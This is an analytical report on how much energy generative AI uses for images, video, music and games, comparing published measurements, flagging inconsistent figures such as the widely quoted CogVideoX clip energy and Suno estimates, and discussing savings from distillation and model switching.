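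Their batch sizes don't apply to images. A language model with 16 requests in its batch produces 16 tokens per pass, while a single 1024 × 1024 image in Flux has 4,096 tokens. An image model could therefore benefit from true 8-bit arithmetic even with one request at a time, if its software used the right circuits.

### Few-step models

Developers can shorten denoising through distillation, which trains a new model to produce in one to four steps roughly what the original produces in dozens. Going from 50 steps to 4 at the same image size would cut the denoising energy by 92%, or by 96% if the distilled model also skipped classifier-free guidance. Encoding the text and decoding the image would then make up a larger share of the total energy.

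Many of the 17 models that Bertazzini and colleagues tested are distilled, which helps explain why their energy use varies so widely. The AI Energy Score table also includes distilled models, but its results for them are puzzling. SDXL Turbo has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion XL and can generate an image in a single step, yet Stable Diffusion XL used only 4.3 times as much energy. SD Turbo, another model designed for one to four steps, used slightly more energy than Mitsua Diffusion One, an ordinary diffusion model.

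One possible explanation is that the turbo models ran with many more steps than they need. Another is image size. SDXL Turbo normally makes 512 × 512 images and Stable Diffusion XL makes 1024 × 1024, and this fourfold difference in pixels could by itself produce a ratio of about 4.3. But the project says it fixed the image size. If both models did make images of the same size, the ratio should have been far larger than 4.3, unless they ran a similar number of steps. In either case, the table probably understates how much distillation saves.

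A better test would run an original model and its distilled version with the recommended number of steps for each, using the same image size, number format and GPU. It would also need to compare the images, because the distilled version saves less overall if users have to generate more images to get one they like.

### Images made token by token

The main rankings provide little information about models that generate images token by token, as some chat models do. All seven image generators in the 2026 tests by Chung and colleagues are diffusion models, as are all twelve in the AI Energy Score.

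In tests by Chung and colleagues, the language model Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per text token on a B200 GPU handling 128 requests at once. If a similar model used the same energy per image token, the GPU would use roughly 214 joules (0.06 Wh) for an image of 1,024 tokens and 0.24 Wh for one of 4,096 tokens.

These values are illustrative and could be far from those of any real service. The energy per token depends heavily on batch size, and outsiders usually don't know how large a commercial model is or how many tokens it uses for a picture. Some systems also write hidden text before drawing, or pass the finished tokens to a diffusion model that produces the final pixels. A useful measurement would therefore have to cover the whole exchange, including any text and second model.

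### Energy per finished task

People rarely stop at their first image, so the energy they use also depends on how many they make. *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 24 design students. Each student had about five minutes to design each of four fictional characters, using a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a local computer.

The students used a different version of the tool for each character. Each version showed either one or four images per prompt, and either finished images or ones paused after 20 of 30 denoising steps. Students could press a button to continue a paused image. Together, the students covered all 24 possible orders of the four versions, so practice and tiredness should not have favoured any version. CodeCarbon recorded the energy used.

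A partly denoised image takes about a third less denoising work than a finished one. Tasks with partly denoised images used about 0.84 Wh less on average than tasks with finished ones, so the students did not cancel out the saving by making more images or completing most of them. Tasks with four images per prompt used about 1.8 Wh more than tasks with one, so any reduction in the number of prompts was too small to offset the extra images.

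After each task, the students rated how well the tool had supported their creativity. Neither the number of images nor the level of denoising significantly affected their ratings, but with only 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. In interviews, 20 students preferred getting four images, mainly because they could compare them, and 15 preferred finished images to partly denoised ones. Some viewed the partly denoised images more favourably after learning that the purpose was to save energy.

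The five-minute guideline also limits what the study can show about finished work, because it encouraged students to stop whether or not they were satisfied. Architecture students made many more attempts in an earlier study with longer sessions, cited by Paludan and colleagues, writing an average of 39.2 prompts in about 80 minutes while designing a cultural centre. At the AI Energy Score's 0.19 to 1.64 Wh per image, making one image per prompt would use between 7 and 64 Wh of GPU energy per session. A tool that made four images per prompt could use up to four times as much.

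## Video: measurements on test machines

Making a few seconds of video can take a GPU less than a second or more than half an hour, so energy figures for video vary much more than those for images. Few of the video figures date from before 2025. Delavande and colleagues found only one earlier published study, which covered a single model, Open-Sora, making two-second clips at 240p. Researchers have since measured about a dozen open models. Some figures for the same model differ by a factor of four or more, mostly because the clips differ.

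### Seven open models on one GPU

Delavande and colleagues ran seven models at their default settings on one H100, using 50 prompts per model:

| Model | Frame size | Frames (length) | Steps | GPU energy | GPU, processor and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 512 × 512 | 16 (1.6 s) | 4 | 0.12 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 704 × 512 | 121 (5.0 s) | 40 | 3.2 Wh | 3.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 720 × 480 | 49 (6.1 s) | 50 | 8.3 Wh | 9.7 Wh |
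| CogVideoX-5B | 720 × 480 | 49 (6.1 s) | 50 | 21.6 Wh | 25.3 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 848 × 480 | 84 (2.8 s) | 64 | 44.7 Wh | 52.1 Wh |
| Wan2.1 1.3B | 1280 × 720 | 81 (5.4 s) | 50 | 78.8 Wh | 90.5 Wh |
| Wan2.1 14B | 1280 × 720 | 81 (5.4 s) | 50 | 359.7 Wh | 415.1 Wh |

The highest total is about 3,000 times the lowest, but the clips are very different. AnimateDiff makes a small, short animation in four steps, while Wan2.1 makes a high-definition clip in 50. Models can also rank differently per clip and per second of video. Mochi used much less energy per clip than Wan2.1 1.3B, but slightly more per second (18.6 Wh against 16.8 Wh).

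The two Wan2.1 models are easier to compare because they ran at the same settings. The larger has nearly 11 times as many parameters but used only 4.6 times as much GPU energy. At this resolution, most of the computation goes into comparing tokens. That work grows in proportion to the network's width, while the number of parameters grows roughly with its square.

The LTX-Video result contains an error, probably in the running time. The reported time of 9.7 seconds and the GPU energy imply an average power of about 1,170 watts, but the chip draws at most about 700. The measuring software assigns memory a nearly constant power, about 38 watts in the longer runs. At that rate, the 0.19 Wh recorded for LTX-Video's memory corresponds to 18 seconds, which would put the GPU's average power at about 630 watts, similar to the other models.

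An earlier test by the same team, Hugging Face's *How Much Power does a SOTA Open Video Model Use?* (2025), used the same type of GPU but ran both Wan2.1 models at 832 × 480 with 60 steps. The smaller Wan2.1 model used 19.7 Wh of GPU energy, slightly less than CogVideoX-5B. At 1280 × 720, the smaller model used more than three times as much as CogVideoX-5B, so the choice of resolution changed which of the two used more energy. For the models whose settings stayed the same, the two tests agreed within about 5%.

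### Five models in their most efficient configurations

Chung and colleagues measured five video models in January 2026, running each with the batch size and number of GPUs that used the least energy. On the B200, a clip took between 26 kJ and 1.16 MJ of GPU energy (7 to 322 Wh). HunyuanVideo used the most, for a clip of 129 frames at 720p. CogVideoX 1.5 5B used more energy than Wan2.1 14B despite having about a third of the parameters, largely because its frames had 2.6 times as many pixels (1360 × 768 against 832 × 480).

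Chung and colleagues compared the energy use of the B200 and the H100 on video in 14 cases, with limits of 100, 500 or 1,000 seconds per video. The B200 used less energy in 11 of them. Its results ranged from 8% less energy to 6% more, with a median saving of 4%. The median saving for text was 35%, probably because the B200's larger memory lets a server handle more requests at once.

Forecasts that rely on newer chips may therefore be too optimistic about energy per clip. Coignion and colleagues project that an unchanged clip will take 58% less GPU energy in 2030 than in 2026. They assume that better software will save about 35%, so replacing nearly all H100s with B200s would have to save roughly 35% of the remainder. They estimated the B200's speed from its theoretical peak, but the measured saving was only 4%.

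### Two figures for Wan2.1 14B

Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh for Wan2.1 14B, which seems to conflict with Chung and colleagues' results. Chung and colleagues report that HunyuanVideo used 1.16 MJ, four times as much as Wan2.1 14B, which puts Wan2.1 14B at about 290 kJ, or 80 Wh. The 360 Wh and 80 Wh figures are both for the GPU alone.

The main difference is resolution. Hugging Face measured 93.8 Wh at 832 × 480 with 60 steps. That scales to about 78 Wh at 50 steps, close to the 80 Wh from the other laboratory. *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing* (Munir, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides a further check at this resolution, using an older GPU.

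| Measurement of Wan2.1 14B | GPU | Frame size | Steps | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delavande and colleagues | H100 | 1280 × 720 | 50 | 360 Wh |
| Hugging Face | H100 | 832 × 480 | 60 | 94 Wh (78 Wh scaled to 50 steps) |
| Chung and colleagues | B200 | 832 × 480 | default | about 80 Wh |
| Munir and colleagues | A100 | 832 × 480 | 50 | 110 Wh (denoising only) |

A 1280 × 720 frame has 2.31 times as many pixels as an 832 × 480 frame. If energy grew in proportion to the pixel count, the 78 Wh clip would take 180 Wh at the higher resolution. If it grew with the square of the pixel count, the clip would take 416 Wh. The measured 360 Wh is much closer to the second figure.

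Proportional growth therefore accounts for about 100 Wh of the 280 Wh gap, and the steeper growth from comparing tokens for the other 180 Wh. The smaller Wan2.1 model follows a similar pattern, using 4.8 times as much energy at the higher resolution.

The same rule doesn't predict differences between models. HunyuanVideo's clip had 3.7 times as many total pixels as Wan2.1 14B's and took 4 times as much energy, whereas squared growth would have meant 13 times as much. The models differ in other ways that affect energy, possibly including how many times they run the network in each step.

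### The 3.4 million joule clip

The most widely quoted figure for AI video comes from MIT Technology Review's May 2025 article on AI's energy footprint, which Masley quotes in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*. An older version of one video model, released in August, made grainy video at eight frames per second and used about 109,000 joules (30 Wh) per clip. Three months later, its developer released a larger version that used about 3.4 million joules (944 Wh) to make a five-second clip at 16 frames per second.

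Bahi identifies the model as a newer version of CogVideoX. The description fits CogVideoX 1.5 5B, which Chung and colleagues tested at 1360 × 768. The older version would then be CogVideoX-2B or CogVideoX-5B, both of which make video at eight frames per second.

The 944 Wh figure is 37 times the 25 Wh that Delavande and colleagues recorded for CogVideoX-5B. Part of the gap comes from the article's doubling rule, which Bahi says was also applied to its video figures. Halving those figures to undo the rule gives 472 Wh for the newer version and 15 Wh for the older one. The 15 Wh figure is consistent with the 8.3 and 21.6 Wh of GPU energy measured for the two early CogVideoX models, since it falls between them.

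The newer version's 472 Wh is still 22 times CogVideoX-5B's 21.6 Wh. An 81-frame clip at 1360 × 768 has five times as many pixels as a CogVideoX-5B clip. It would use about 108 Wh if energy use grew in proportion to the number of pixels, and about 540 Wh if it grew with the square of that number. So 472 Wh is possible in principle, but other evidence suggests that the lower end of this range is more realistic.

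CogVideoX's developers list a running time of about 550 seconds for a five-second clip on an H100. Even at the chip's full 700 watts, that run would use only 107 Wh. The chip would need about 40 minutes at full power to use 472 Wh. In tests by Chung and colleagues, no video model used more than 322 Wh, and CogVideoX 1.5 5B used less than that.

The passage Masley quotes doesn't specify the GPU, resolution or number of steps, so the cause of the remaining gap is uncertain. A less efficient GPU, slower software or a set-up that kept moving parts of the model in and out of memory could each have raised the result. On an H100, 120 to 210 Wh for the whole server seems more likely. The lower value adds 15% to the GPU's 107 Wh to account for the processor and memory, as in the measurements of Wan2.1, and the higher value doubles the GPU's figure.

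Some people who run these models doubted the figure. Masley at first accepted it and advised readers to avoid making AI video, then reported that many people had written to say it seemed too high. One practitioner estimated the energy use of several open models by multiplying their running times by the GPU's rated power, then doubling the result to include the rest of the system. The estimates for 81-frame clips ranged from 7 to 214 Wh, with CogVideoX the highest.

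Rated power is a fair guide to actual power use when generating video, so these estimates are good evidence that 944 Wh is not typical. However, the lowest estimates are for small frames and optimised software. The practitioner estimated that the GPU used 54 Wh for Wan2.1 at 720p, less than the 79 Wh that Delavande and colleagues measured for even the smaller Wan2.1 model with standard software.

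### Ways to use less energy per clip

The largest measured energy reductions come from distilled models, which need only a few denoising steps. Munir and colleagues tested two distilled versions of Wan2.1 14B, called FastVideo and TurboDiffusion, at 832 × 480. The original model used 394 kJ per clip in 50 steps. FastVideo used 9.4 kJ in three steps and TurboDiffusion used 8.3 kJ in four, both about 98% less.

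Fewer steps can't account for all of the energy saving. Going from 50 steps to 4 and dropping classifier-free guidance would together cut energy only to a twenty-fifth, but TurboDiffusion used less than a forty-seventh. Both versions include other changes that make each step faster.

Distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's output. Munir and colleagues generated several clips from each prompt, starting from different random noise, and scored how much the clips differed. FastVideo scored 0.27, about half the original model's 0.51, while TurboDiffusion scored slightly higher than the original, at 0.61. Someone who wants several distinct ideas from one prompt might therefore have to generate more clips with FastVideo, which would reduce the saving.

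Other methods keep the original model but reduce the work it does. Wan2.1's developers describe two, caching and 8-bit attention, which together would cut the 14B model's energy use at 720p from 360 Wh to about 175 Wh if both speed-ups applied in full and power stayed the same. Batching saves much less. Coignion and colleagues cite *Lights, Camera, Carbon*, a July 2026 study by Jegham, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni, which found that energy per video varied by only 3.3% across batches of one to four.

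Munir and colleagues developed a method called TRACK, which switches between a large and a small model during denoising. The two models must use the same compressed format, so that one can continue from the other's partly denoised clip. The researchers first run the large model on a set of sample prompts. At each step they also give the small model the same input and compare the two predictions:

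disagreement = size of the difference between the predictions ÷ size of the large model's prediction

They average the result over the prompts and assign the steps with the least disagreement to the small model. They do this calibration once for each pair of models. When a user requests a clip, only one model runs at each step.

For Wan2.1, disagreement was highest at the beginning and end. The early steps set the overall structure of the clip and the last ones add fine detail, so the small model could most safely take over in between. It handled 30 of the 50 steps. The team measured the GPU energy used for denoising on an A100:

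| Large model | Steps (run by the small model) | Large model only | With switching | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 14B | 50 (30) | 109.6 Wh | 55.5 Wh | 49.3% |
| Cosmos 3 Super, with Nano | 35 (24) | 56.7 Wh | 27.0 Wh | 52.5% |
| Cosmos 3 Super, with Edge | 35 (24) | 59.3 Wh | 23.9 Wh | 59.7% |
| FastVideo | 3 (2) | 2.6 Wh | 1.2 Wh | 54.4% |
| TurboDiffusion | 4 (2) | 2.3 Wh | 1.3 Wh | 45.6% |

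The Wan2.1 saving agrees well with tests by Hugging Face, in which the 1.3B model used 21% as much GPU energy as the 14B model at this resolution. Running 60% of the steps on the smaller model should therefore save about 47%, close to the measured 49.3%.

The team also asked people to compare clips made with and without switching. For Wan2.1, participants preferred the look of the switched version in 33% of comparisons and the original in 38%, and called the rest ties. With about 150 judgments, that difference could easily be chance. The main practical drawback of switching is that the server needs enough memory to store both models.

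Savings from different methods don't simply multiply. For example, a model with only three or four steps has few chances to use caching. Munir and colleagues left out text encoding and decoding, which add almost nothing to the energy use of a 110 Wh clip but could be a noticeable share of a 1.2 Wh one.

### Models from 2026 and video with sound

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, but Cosmos 3 was released in 2026. Its largest version, Super, has 64 billion parameters but used about half as much energy as Wan2.1 14B for a clip of the same size. It ran 35 steps instead of 50, which explains a 30% reduction, and each step also used about a quarter less energy.

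This comparison is uncertain. At 16 bits per number, 64 billion parameters would take up 128 gigabytes of memory, but the largest A100 has 80. The model presumably ran at lower precision or with only some of its parameters loaded at a time, and either would affect the energy it used. The team also measured Super on its own twice, once for each partner model, and the results differed by 4.5%, so differences of a few per cent in such tests may not be meaningful.

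Even fewer energy measurements exist for models that generate sound together with video. Delavande and colleagues point out that commercial systems such as Google's Veo produce sound, and that how much the sound adds to energy use is unexplored. Coignion and colleagues leave sound out of their model of the industry.

Running times give some indication of the computing needed to generate video and sound together. *Talker-T2AV* (2026) describes a model that generates a talking face and its voice together, and compares its speed with that of similar systems on one Nvidia H20 GPU. The model generates the clip piece by piece, at about playback speed. The competing systems that denoise sound and picture with two linked networks need minutes of computing for each second of video.

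Nvidia rates the H20 at 400 watts, so a minute of computing uses at most 6.7 Wh. A five-second clip would use up to about 0.6 Wh with the fast model, and up to 67 Wh with a system that needed two minutes of computing per second of video. These are rough upper limits for sound and picture combined. Measuring sound's share would require running the same model with and without its sound network.

### Video compared with images and text

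There is no single ratio between the energy of a video and that of an image or a text answer. Published figures support very different ones:

| Source | Video | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavande and colleagues | Wan2.1 1.3B at 720p, about 90 Wh | average image in a 2023 survey, 2.9 Wh | 30 |
| Delavande and colleagues | the same clip | average text generation in that survey, 0.047 Wh | 2,000 |
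| MIT Technology Review | newer CogVideoX, 944 Wh | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium image in 50 steps, 1.2 Wh | 770 |
| Bahi | reference clip, 124 Wh | reference image, 1.2 Wh | 100 |
| Bahi | reference clip, 124 Wh | short chat answer, 0.34 Wh | 360 |

The ratio of 30 for images is probably too low today, because it uses the high average from the 2023 survey of older image models. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used 0.32 Wh of GPU energy per image, about 1/250 of what the same Wan2.1 clip used. The ratio of 770 relies on the doubtful CogVideoX figure. Using 107 Wh of GPU energy instead, and counting only GPU energy for the image too, lowers it to about 175.

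The ratio of 2,000 for text is also misleading, because "text generation" in the 2023 survey meant producing only ten tokens, or a few words. A normal chatbot answer contains hundreds of tokens. The ratio is about 300 if we add data-centre overhead to the same Wan2.1 clip and compare it with Bahi's short chat answer.

Bahi's ratios depend on very few clips. The reference value for video is the median of three estimates: LTX-Video at 4.3 Wh, Wan2.1 14B at 124 Wh and the newer CogVideoX at 944 Wh. That median is therefore the Wan2.1 result at 832 × 480, plus an allowance for data-centre overhead. The median of all nine video estimates in the database is 29 Wh, only about 85 times the energy of a short chat answer.

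The energy gap between generating video and answering in text varies widely, even in one laboratory's tests on one type of GPU. In the B200 tests by Chung and colleagues, text conversations averaged 184 joules per answer, and difficult science questions that required long reasoning averaged 4,625. The least demanding video model used about 6 times as much energy as the average reasoning answer, and the most demanding used about 6,300 times as much as the average conversational answer.

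The ratio of video to text energy also depends on how researchers run the text model. Hugging Face compares its clips with a polite reply from Llama 3 8B, which took 0.245 Wh. The MIT Technology Review article gives 57 joules (0.016 Wh) of GPU energy per answer for the similar Llama 3.1 8B, about a fifteenth as much. Different measurement boundaries and answer lengths may explain some of the gap, but batching is probably important too. Batching saves far more energy for text than for video, so a test that handles one request at a time gives a lower ratio than a busy commercial service would.

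## Music and games: what has been measured and what is guessed

Sound compresses into far fewer numbers than video, so generating a song should take much less computation than generating a clip. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an open music model that compresses stereo sound into 25 positions per second and then merges them in pairs, so a four-minute song has 3,000 tokens. The five-second 720p clip from the smaller Wan2.1 model has about 76,000. The music model's network has about 2 billion parameters and runs 8 denoising steps. At two FLOPs per parameter for each token and step, the song takes about 96 trillion FLOPs, plus a little more for comparing the tokens with one another. That is roughly 1/1,900 of the clip's 183 quadrillion.

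Yet the figures in circulation for commercial music services range from 50 to 80 Wh per track or segment, not far from the 79 Wh of GPU energy that the smaller Wan2.1 model used for that clip.

### Short sounds and the trade-off with quality

Passoni and colleagues (2025), in *Diffused Responsibility*, studied the energy use of seven text-to-audio diffusion models, which turn a written description into sound. They varied the generation settings, including the number of denoising steps, and compared the energy used with the quality of the result. They looked for "Pareto-optimal" settings, where no other setting gives better sound without using more energy, or uses less energy without making the sound worse.

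As with images, energy should rise roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but more steps may not improve quality. Gong and colleagues distilled ACE-Step 1.5 from 50 steps to 8 and dropped classifier-free guidance, which together cut passes through the network from 100 to 8. They report that the distilled model sounds better than the original, and they report a 200-fold speed-up. The reduction in passes explains only a factor of 12.5, so the rest must come from other changes or from a slow baseline.

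*Investigating the Performance and Energy Costs of Replicating Band-Split RNN* (2026) covers a model that separates a finished song into its vocals and instruments. Training the model for longer improved the separation by only 0.2 decibels but used 54% more energy.

### Training in music research

In *Green MIR?*, Holzapfel, Kaila and Jääskeläinen (2024) examined how fully music researchers disclose their energy use. They read 113 papers from ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval. Eighty, from 2017 to 2023, introduced models that generate music. The other 33, from 2022 and 2023, used GPUs to analyse music.

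Only 26 papers (23%) reported both the hardware and the training time. Of the 80 papers on generation, 60 reported neither. A search of those papers for words such as "energy", "carbon" and "kWh" found no matches.

For the 26 documented papers, the team estimated training energy by multiplying the number of processors by the training time and each processor's rated power. The median was 18.46 kWh for one training run. The mean was much higher, at 224.8 kWh, because one paper, with four models, accounts for 4,375 kWh, about three-quarters of the total. The three papers that used the most energy all came from big technology companies. Generative models did not clearly use more energy than analytical ones.

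Holzapfel and colleagues then estimated the energy used to train models for all the papers at one conference. They assumed that 52 papers used deep-learning models, assigned each the median training energy, and multiplied the total by 20 to allow for experiments and failed runs. Their estimate was 19.2 MWh, or about 7.6 tonnes of CO2.

The published estimate is probably too low because it uses the median energy per paper, and a total should be estimated from the mean. Using the mean of 224.8 kWh for the 52 papers and applying the same multiplier gives 234 MWh. Excluding the paper with the highest energy use lowers the mean to 59 kWh and the total to 61 MWh, which is still three times the published estimate. The few papers that disclose their computing may also not be typical.

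Later evidence from one project suggests that the multiplier of 20 is reasonable or somewhat low. *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026) reports the energy one team used to replicate a published model whose code was incomplete. The whole project took 23 MWh, more than 32 times the energy used to train the best version and 136 times that for the basic one.

### The figures for Suno, Udio and Lyria

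Suno and Udio are commercial services that produce complete songs from a written prompt, and Lyria is Google's music model. A website called Know Your Compute publishes energy figures for all three:

| Service | Energy | Output it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Suno | 75 Wh | one minute, one query or one track |
| Suno v5.5 | 80 Wh | "one track or segment" |
| Udio | 70 Wh | 30-second clip |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 50 Wh | one minute or one query |

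Know Your Compute's *Suno Environmental Impact* notes that Suno has released no official energy data and describes its own numbers as "rough estimates based on GPU runtime extrapolation". It doesn't state the running time, the GPU or the model behind the extrapolation.

For a three-minute song, the unit alone triples the estimate, from 75 Wh if the Suno figure is per track to 225 Wh if it is per minute.

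The emissions figures don't follow from the energy figures. At the stated carbon intensity of 450 g per kWh, 75 Wh would produce 34 g of CO2, but the site gives 30 g. The discrepancy is larger in Know Your Compute's *Lyria 3 Pro Environmental Impact*, where 50 Wh at 300 g per kWh would produce 15 g, but the site gives 6.5 g. The ranking of Lyria as the most efficient of the services is therefore poorly supported.

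*The Environmental Cost of AI Music*, published by Mureka, a company that sells AI music, estimates that generating a track emits 15–30 g of CO2 equivalent and compares that to streaming a song. At the article's carbon intensity of 0.23 kg per kWh, this implies 65–130 Wh per track, as much electricity as the figure that Know Your Compute labels "extreme".

Some claims give power instead of energy. According to Q107's radio feature *Ongoing History Daily*, an AI system takes 2.7 billion watts to process a few sentences. Watts measure power, so the figure means little without a duration. It would also be nearly 6% of the average power used by all the world's data centres, based on the International Energy Agency's estimate that they use 415 billion kWh a year.

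### What open music models would use

Generation times for open models offer a better starting point. Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-Step*, timed three models on an RTX 4090, which Nvidia rates at 450 watts. Multiplying the times by that power gives an approximate upper limit on the GPU's energy for each minute of music:

| Model | How it generates | GPU time | GPU energy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
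| ACE-Step | diffusion | 3.8 s | 0.48 Wh |
| DiffRhythm | diffusion | 6.0 s | 0.75 Wh |
| YuE | token by token | 723 s | 90 Wh |

The 75 Wh figure for Suno is close to the result for YuE, the slowest of the three models. Extrapolating from a model like YuE that runs one request at a time would give a similar figure.

Gong and colleagues believe that Suno and Udio use language models that first generate tokens and then refine them into sound, which makes YuE a relevant comparison. But YuE's figure of 90 Wh per minute of music is probably far too high for a commercial service, because a model that generates token by token rarely draws its GPU's full power and a busy service would process many requests together. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that estimates for text models are 4 to 20 times too high when they leave out such optimisations.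 The same correction would lower YuE's figure to between 4.5 and 23 Wh.

YuE's generation time is also uncertain. In the ACE-Step paper's table, ACE-Step runs 188 times as fast as YuE, but in the paper's summary it runs 15 times as fast as models like YuE. If the smaller number were right for YuE, generating a minute of music with it would take about 7 Wh.

### A bounded estimate for one song

ACE-Step 1.5 is useful for estimating energy use because its quality is close to that of commercial services. In blind comparisons, listeners placed it between Suno v4.5 and v5. Its developers say it generates a full song in under two seconds on an A100 GPU. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a study of an Arabic language model, uses a power figure of 400 watts for that GPU. Two seconds at 400 watts is 800 joules, or 0.22 Wh.

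That time probably covers only the diffusion network that produces the sound. ACE-Step 1.5 can also use a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to plan the song. The language model writes out the tempo, key and structure, then five audio codes for each second of music. A four-minute song has 1,200 codes, and the text might bring the total to 1,500 tokens. Generating that many tokens in under two seconds would be very fast for one request on an A100.

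The Noor study estimates 26 joules per token for a language model with 13 billion parameters handling one request at a time. At that rate, the planning would take 39,000 joules, or 10.8 Wh. This figure is on the high side, because Noor is nearly eight times as large as the planner. If energy per token were proportional to model size, the planning would take about 1.4 Wh.

| Four-minute song with ACE-Step 1.5 | GPU only | GPU energy doubled for the rest of the server |
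|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.2 Wh | 0.4 Wh |
| With the planner, scaled to its size | 1.6 Wh | 3.3 Wh |
| With the planner at Noor's rate | 11 Wh | 22 Wh |

The highest value is 5.5 Wh per minute of music, about 1/14 of the figure for Suno, and the middle value is 0.8 Wh per minute, about 1/90. These values were calculated, not measured, and Suno may use a much larger model. But they show that music of similar quality can be made with far less than 75 Wh per minute.

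The published time on a home computer with an RTX 3090 is under 10 seconds. Nvidia rates that card at 350 watts, so generating the sound would use at most about 1 Wh, again probably not counting the planner.

### Testing 75 Wh against Suno's volume

Suno's users were generating more than 7 million songs a day, according to fundraising documents that Goldman (2026) cites in *What Suno's $5.4 billion valuation says about the future of AI*. At 75 Wh each, the songs would take 525 MWh a day, an average of about 22 megawatts. A large company could use that much electricity, so the total alone doesn't rule out 75 Wh per song.

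The cost of the hardware is a stronger test. If GPUs use half of the data centre's 75 Wh per song, each song would occupy an H100 at full power for 193 seconds. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about 11 cents per song, $750,000 a day or $274 million a year.

Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, puts Suno's annual recurring revenue at $300 million. Generation at $750,000 a day would use nearly all of it. If the 75 Wh were for one minute of music, a three-minute song would cost three times as much to generate, and the total would far exceed revenue. Blunt Magazine's *Suno Users Create 7 Million Songs Per Day* also reports, from an investor pitch deck, that Suno had spent over $32 million on computing since January 2024, which would cover about six weeks at $750,000 a day.

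The spending figure may cover only training, a growing company can run at a loss, and the rental price is an assumption. Even so, 75 Wh per song, and especially 75 Wh per minute, is hard to reconcile with the figures investors have seen.

### Art and sound generated during development

A game can use generative AI in three ways. Developers can generate pictures, music or dialogue while making the game. The player's machine can use a neural network to enlarge frames or add new ones. Or a model can generate everything the player sees.

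In the first case, most of the energy is used before anyone plays. Measurements of images and video indicate the likely amount. Generating 100,000 images would use 164 kWh of GPU energy at 1.64 Wh each, the least efficient result in the AI Energy Score table. A thousand songs at 3.3 Wh each would add about 3 kWh, and a thousand 720p video clips from Wan2.1 14B would use 360 kWh.

The total is about 530 kWh. For a game played for a million hours, that is about 0.5 Wh per hour of play. For a small game played for 10,000 hours, it is 53 Wh per hour, which is no longer negligible. These quantities are invented for illustration, and a real studio would have to count rejected attempts as well as the assets it kept. A game that generates new dialogue or scenery during play keeps using energy to generate them for as long as people play.

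### Upscaling and frame generation

Many games now draw each frame at a lower resolution and enlarge it with a neural network. A game that enlarges a 2560 × 1440 frame to 3840 × 2160 draws 44% as many pixels as it would at full resolution. Frame generation adds frames that the game never drew. The software computes them from the surrounding frames and the movement of objects.

Both techniques do less conventional drawing per displayed frame, but they don't necessarily use less electricity. If nothing limits the frame rate, the graphics card still runs at full load and displays more frames. A card running at 300 watts would still use 300 Wh in an hour of play if the frame rate doubled from 60 to 120 frames per second, although the energy per frame would halve.

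A player who caps the frame rate can save energy, because the card finishes its work sooner and spends more time idle. The saving is the energy of the drawing avoided minus the energy the neural network uses. To measure it, a tester would need to run the same scene with the neural network on and off, at the same output resolution and frame rate, and compare readings from a meter at the wall.

The same technique could also reduce the computation needed by models that generate whole games. *Fewer, Better Frames* (2026) describes a proof of concept that combines such a model with AMD's frame-generation software.

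### How a model can generate a whole game

World models generate the frames of an interactive scene in response to a player's actions. Ordinary video models would use far too much energy for this. An hour at 60 frames per second has 216,000 frames, or 2,667 clips of 81 frames. Hugging Face's test of the smaller Wan2.1 model, scaled to 50 steps, gives about 16.4 Wh per clip at 832 × 480, or about 44 kWh of GPU energy for the hour. The clips would also take much longer to generate than to play.

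*Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs in real time on one gaming graphics card. A simple game engine tracks the rules, the score and the position of every object, and draws the scene as plain coloured blocks. A video model with 5 billion parameters then turns the blocks into detailed pictures, four frames at a time.

The game model uses 405 tokens for each group of four frames, compared with 1,560 in Wan2.1 at nearly the same resolution. Its network runs once or twice to denoise the frames and once more to store the result as a reference for later frames, while Wan2.1 needs 100 passes. Multiplying tokens by passes gives the game model between 1/190 and 1/130 of Wan2.1's work per frame, so it needs less computation overall despite being larger.

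On an RTX 5090, the system reaches 83 frames per second with one denoising step and 57 with two. With one step and a fixed text description, it reaches 67 on an RTX 5080 and 58 on an RTX 5070 Ti. Nvidia rates the three cards at 575, 360 and 300 watts. At those ratings, the 5070 Ti would use the least energy for an hour of play at close to 60 frames per second. Players can also ask a separate AI agent to rewrite the game's rules, which takes additional energy.

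*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a model of the car-football game Rocket League. MIRA predicts the match entirely from earlier frames and the players' key presses, without a game engine. It generates the views of all four players at 20 frames per second on one B200 GPU.

### Earlier and larger systems

The first playable systems were slower. GameNGen, a 2024 model from Google researchers, generated the 1993 shooter *Doom* at about 20 frames per second on one of Google's own chips. Oasis, from the companies Decart and Etched, ran at a similar rate on Nvidia H100s. Willison's *Genie 2* describes Oasis as a Minecraft clone that generated each frame from the one before and lost the surroundings whenever the player looked straight up or down. If one player had sole use of an H100, the GPU would use up to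 700 Wh in an hour.

A larger world model may need several GPUs for one player, because it has to finish the next group of frames while the current one is on screen. If it doesn't, the game freezes, whereas a chatbot can make its user wait a little longer. *Swerve, Don't Wait* (2026) gives the time limit for each pass through the network as L/K seconds, where L is how many seconds the group of frames plays and K is the number of passes it takes. For a one-second group with four passes, the limit is a quarter of a second per pass.

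The paper gives the example of HY-WorldPlay, which runs at 24 frames per second on multiple GPUs, but a table in *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) lists HY-WorldPlay 1.5 as running in real time on one GPU. The two sources may refer to different versions, resolutions or settings. The number of GPUs matters for energy use, since one H100 would use up to 0.7 kWh in an hour and eight would use up to 5.6 kWh.

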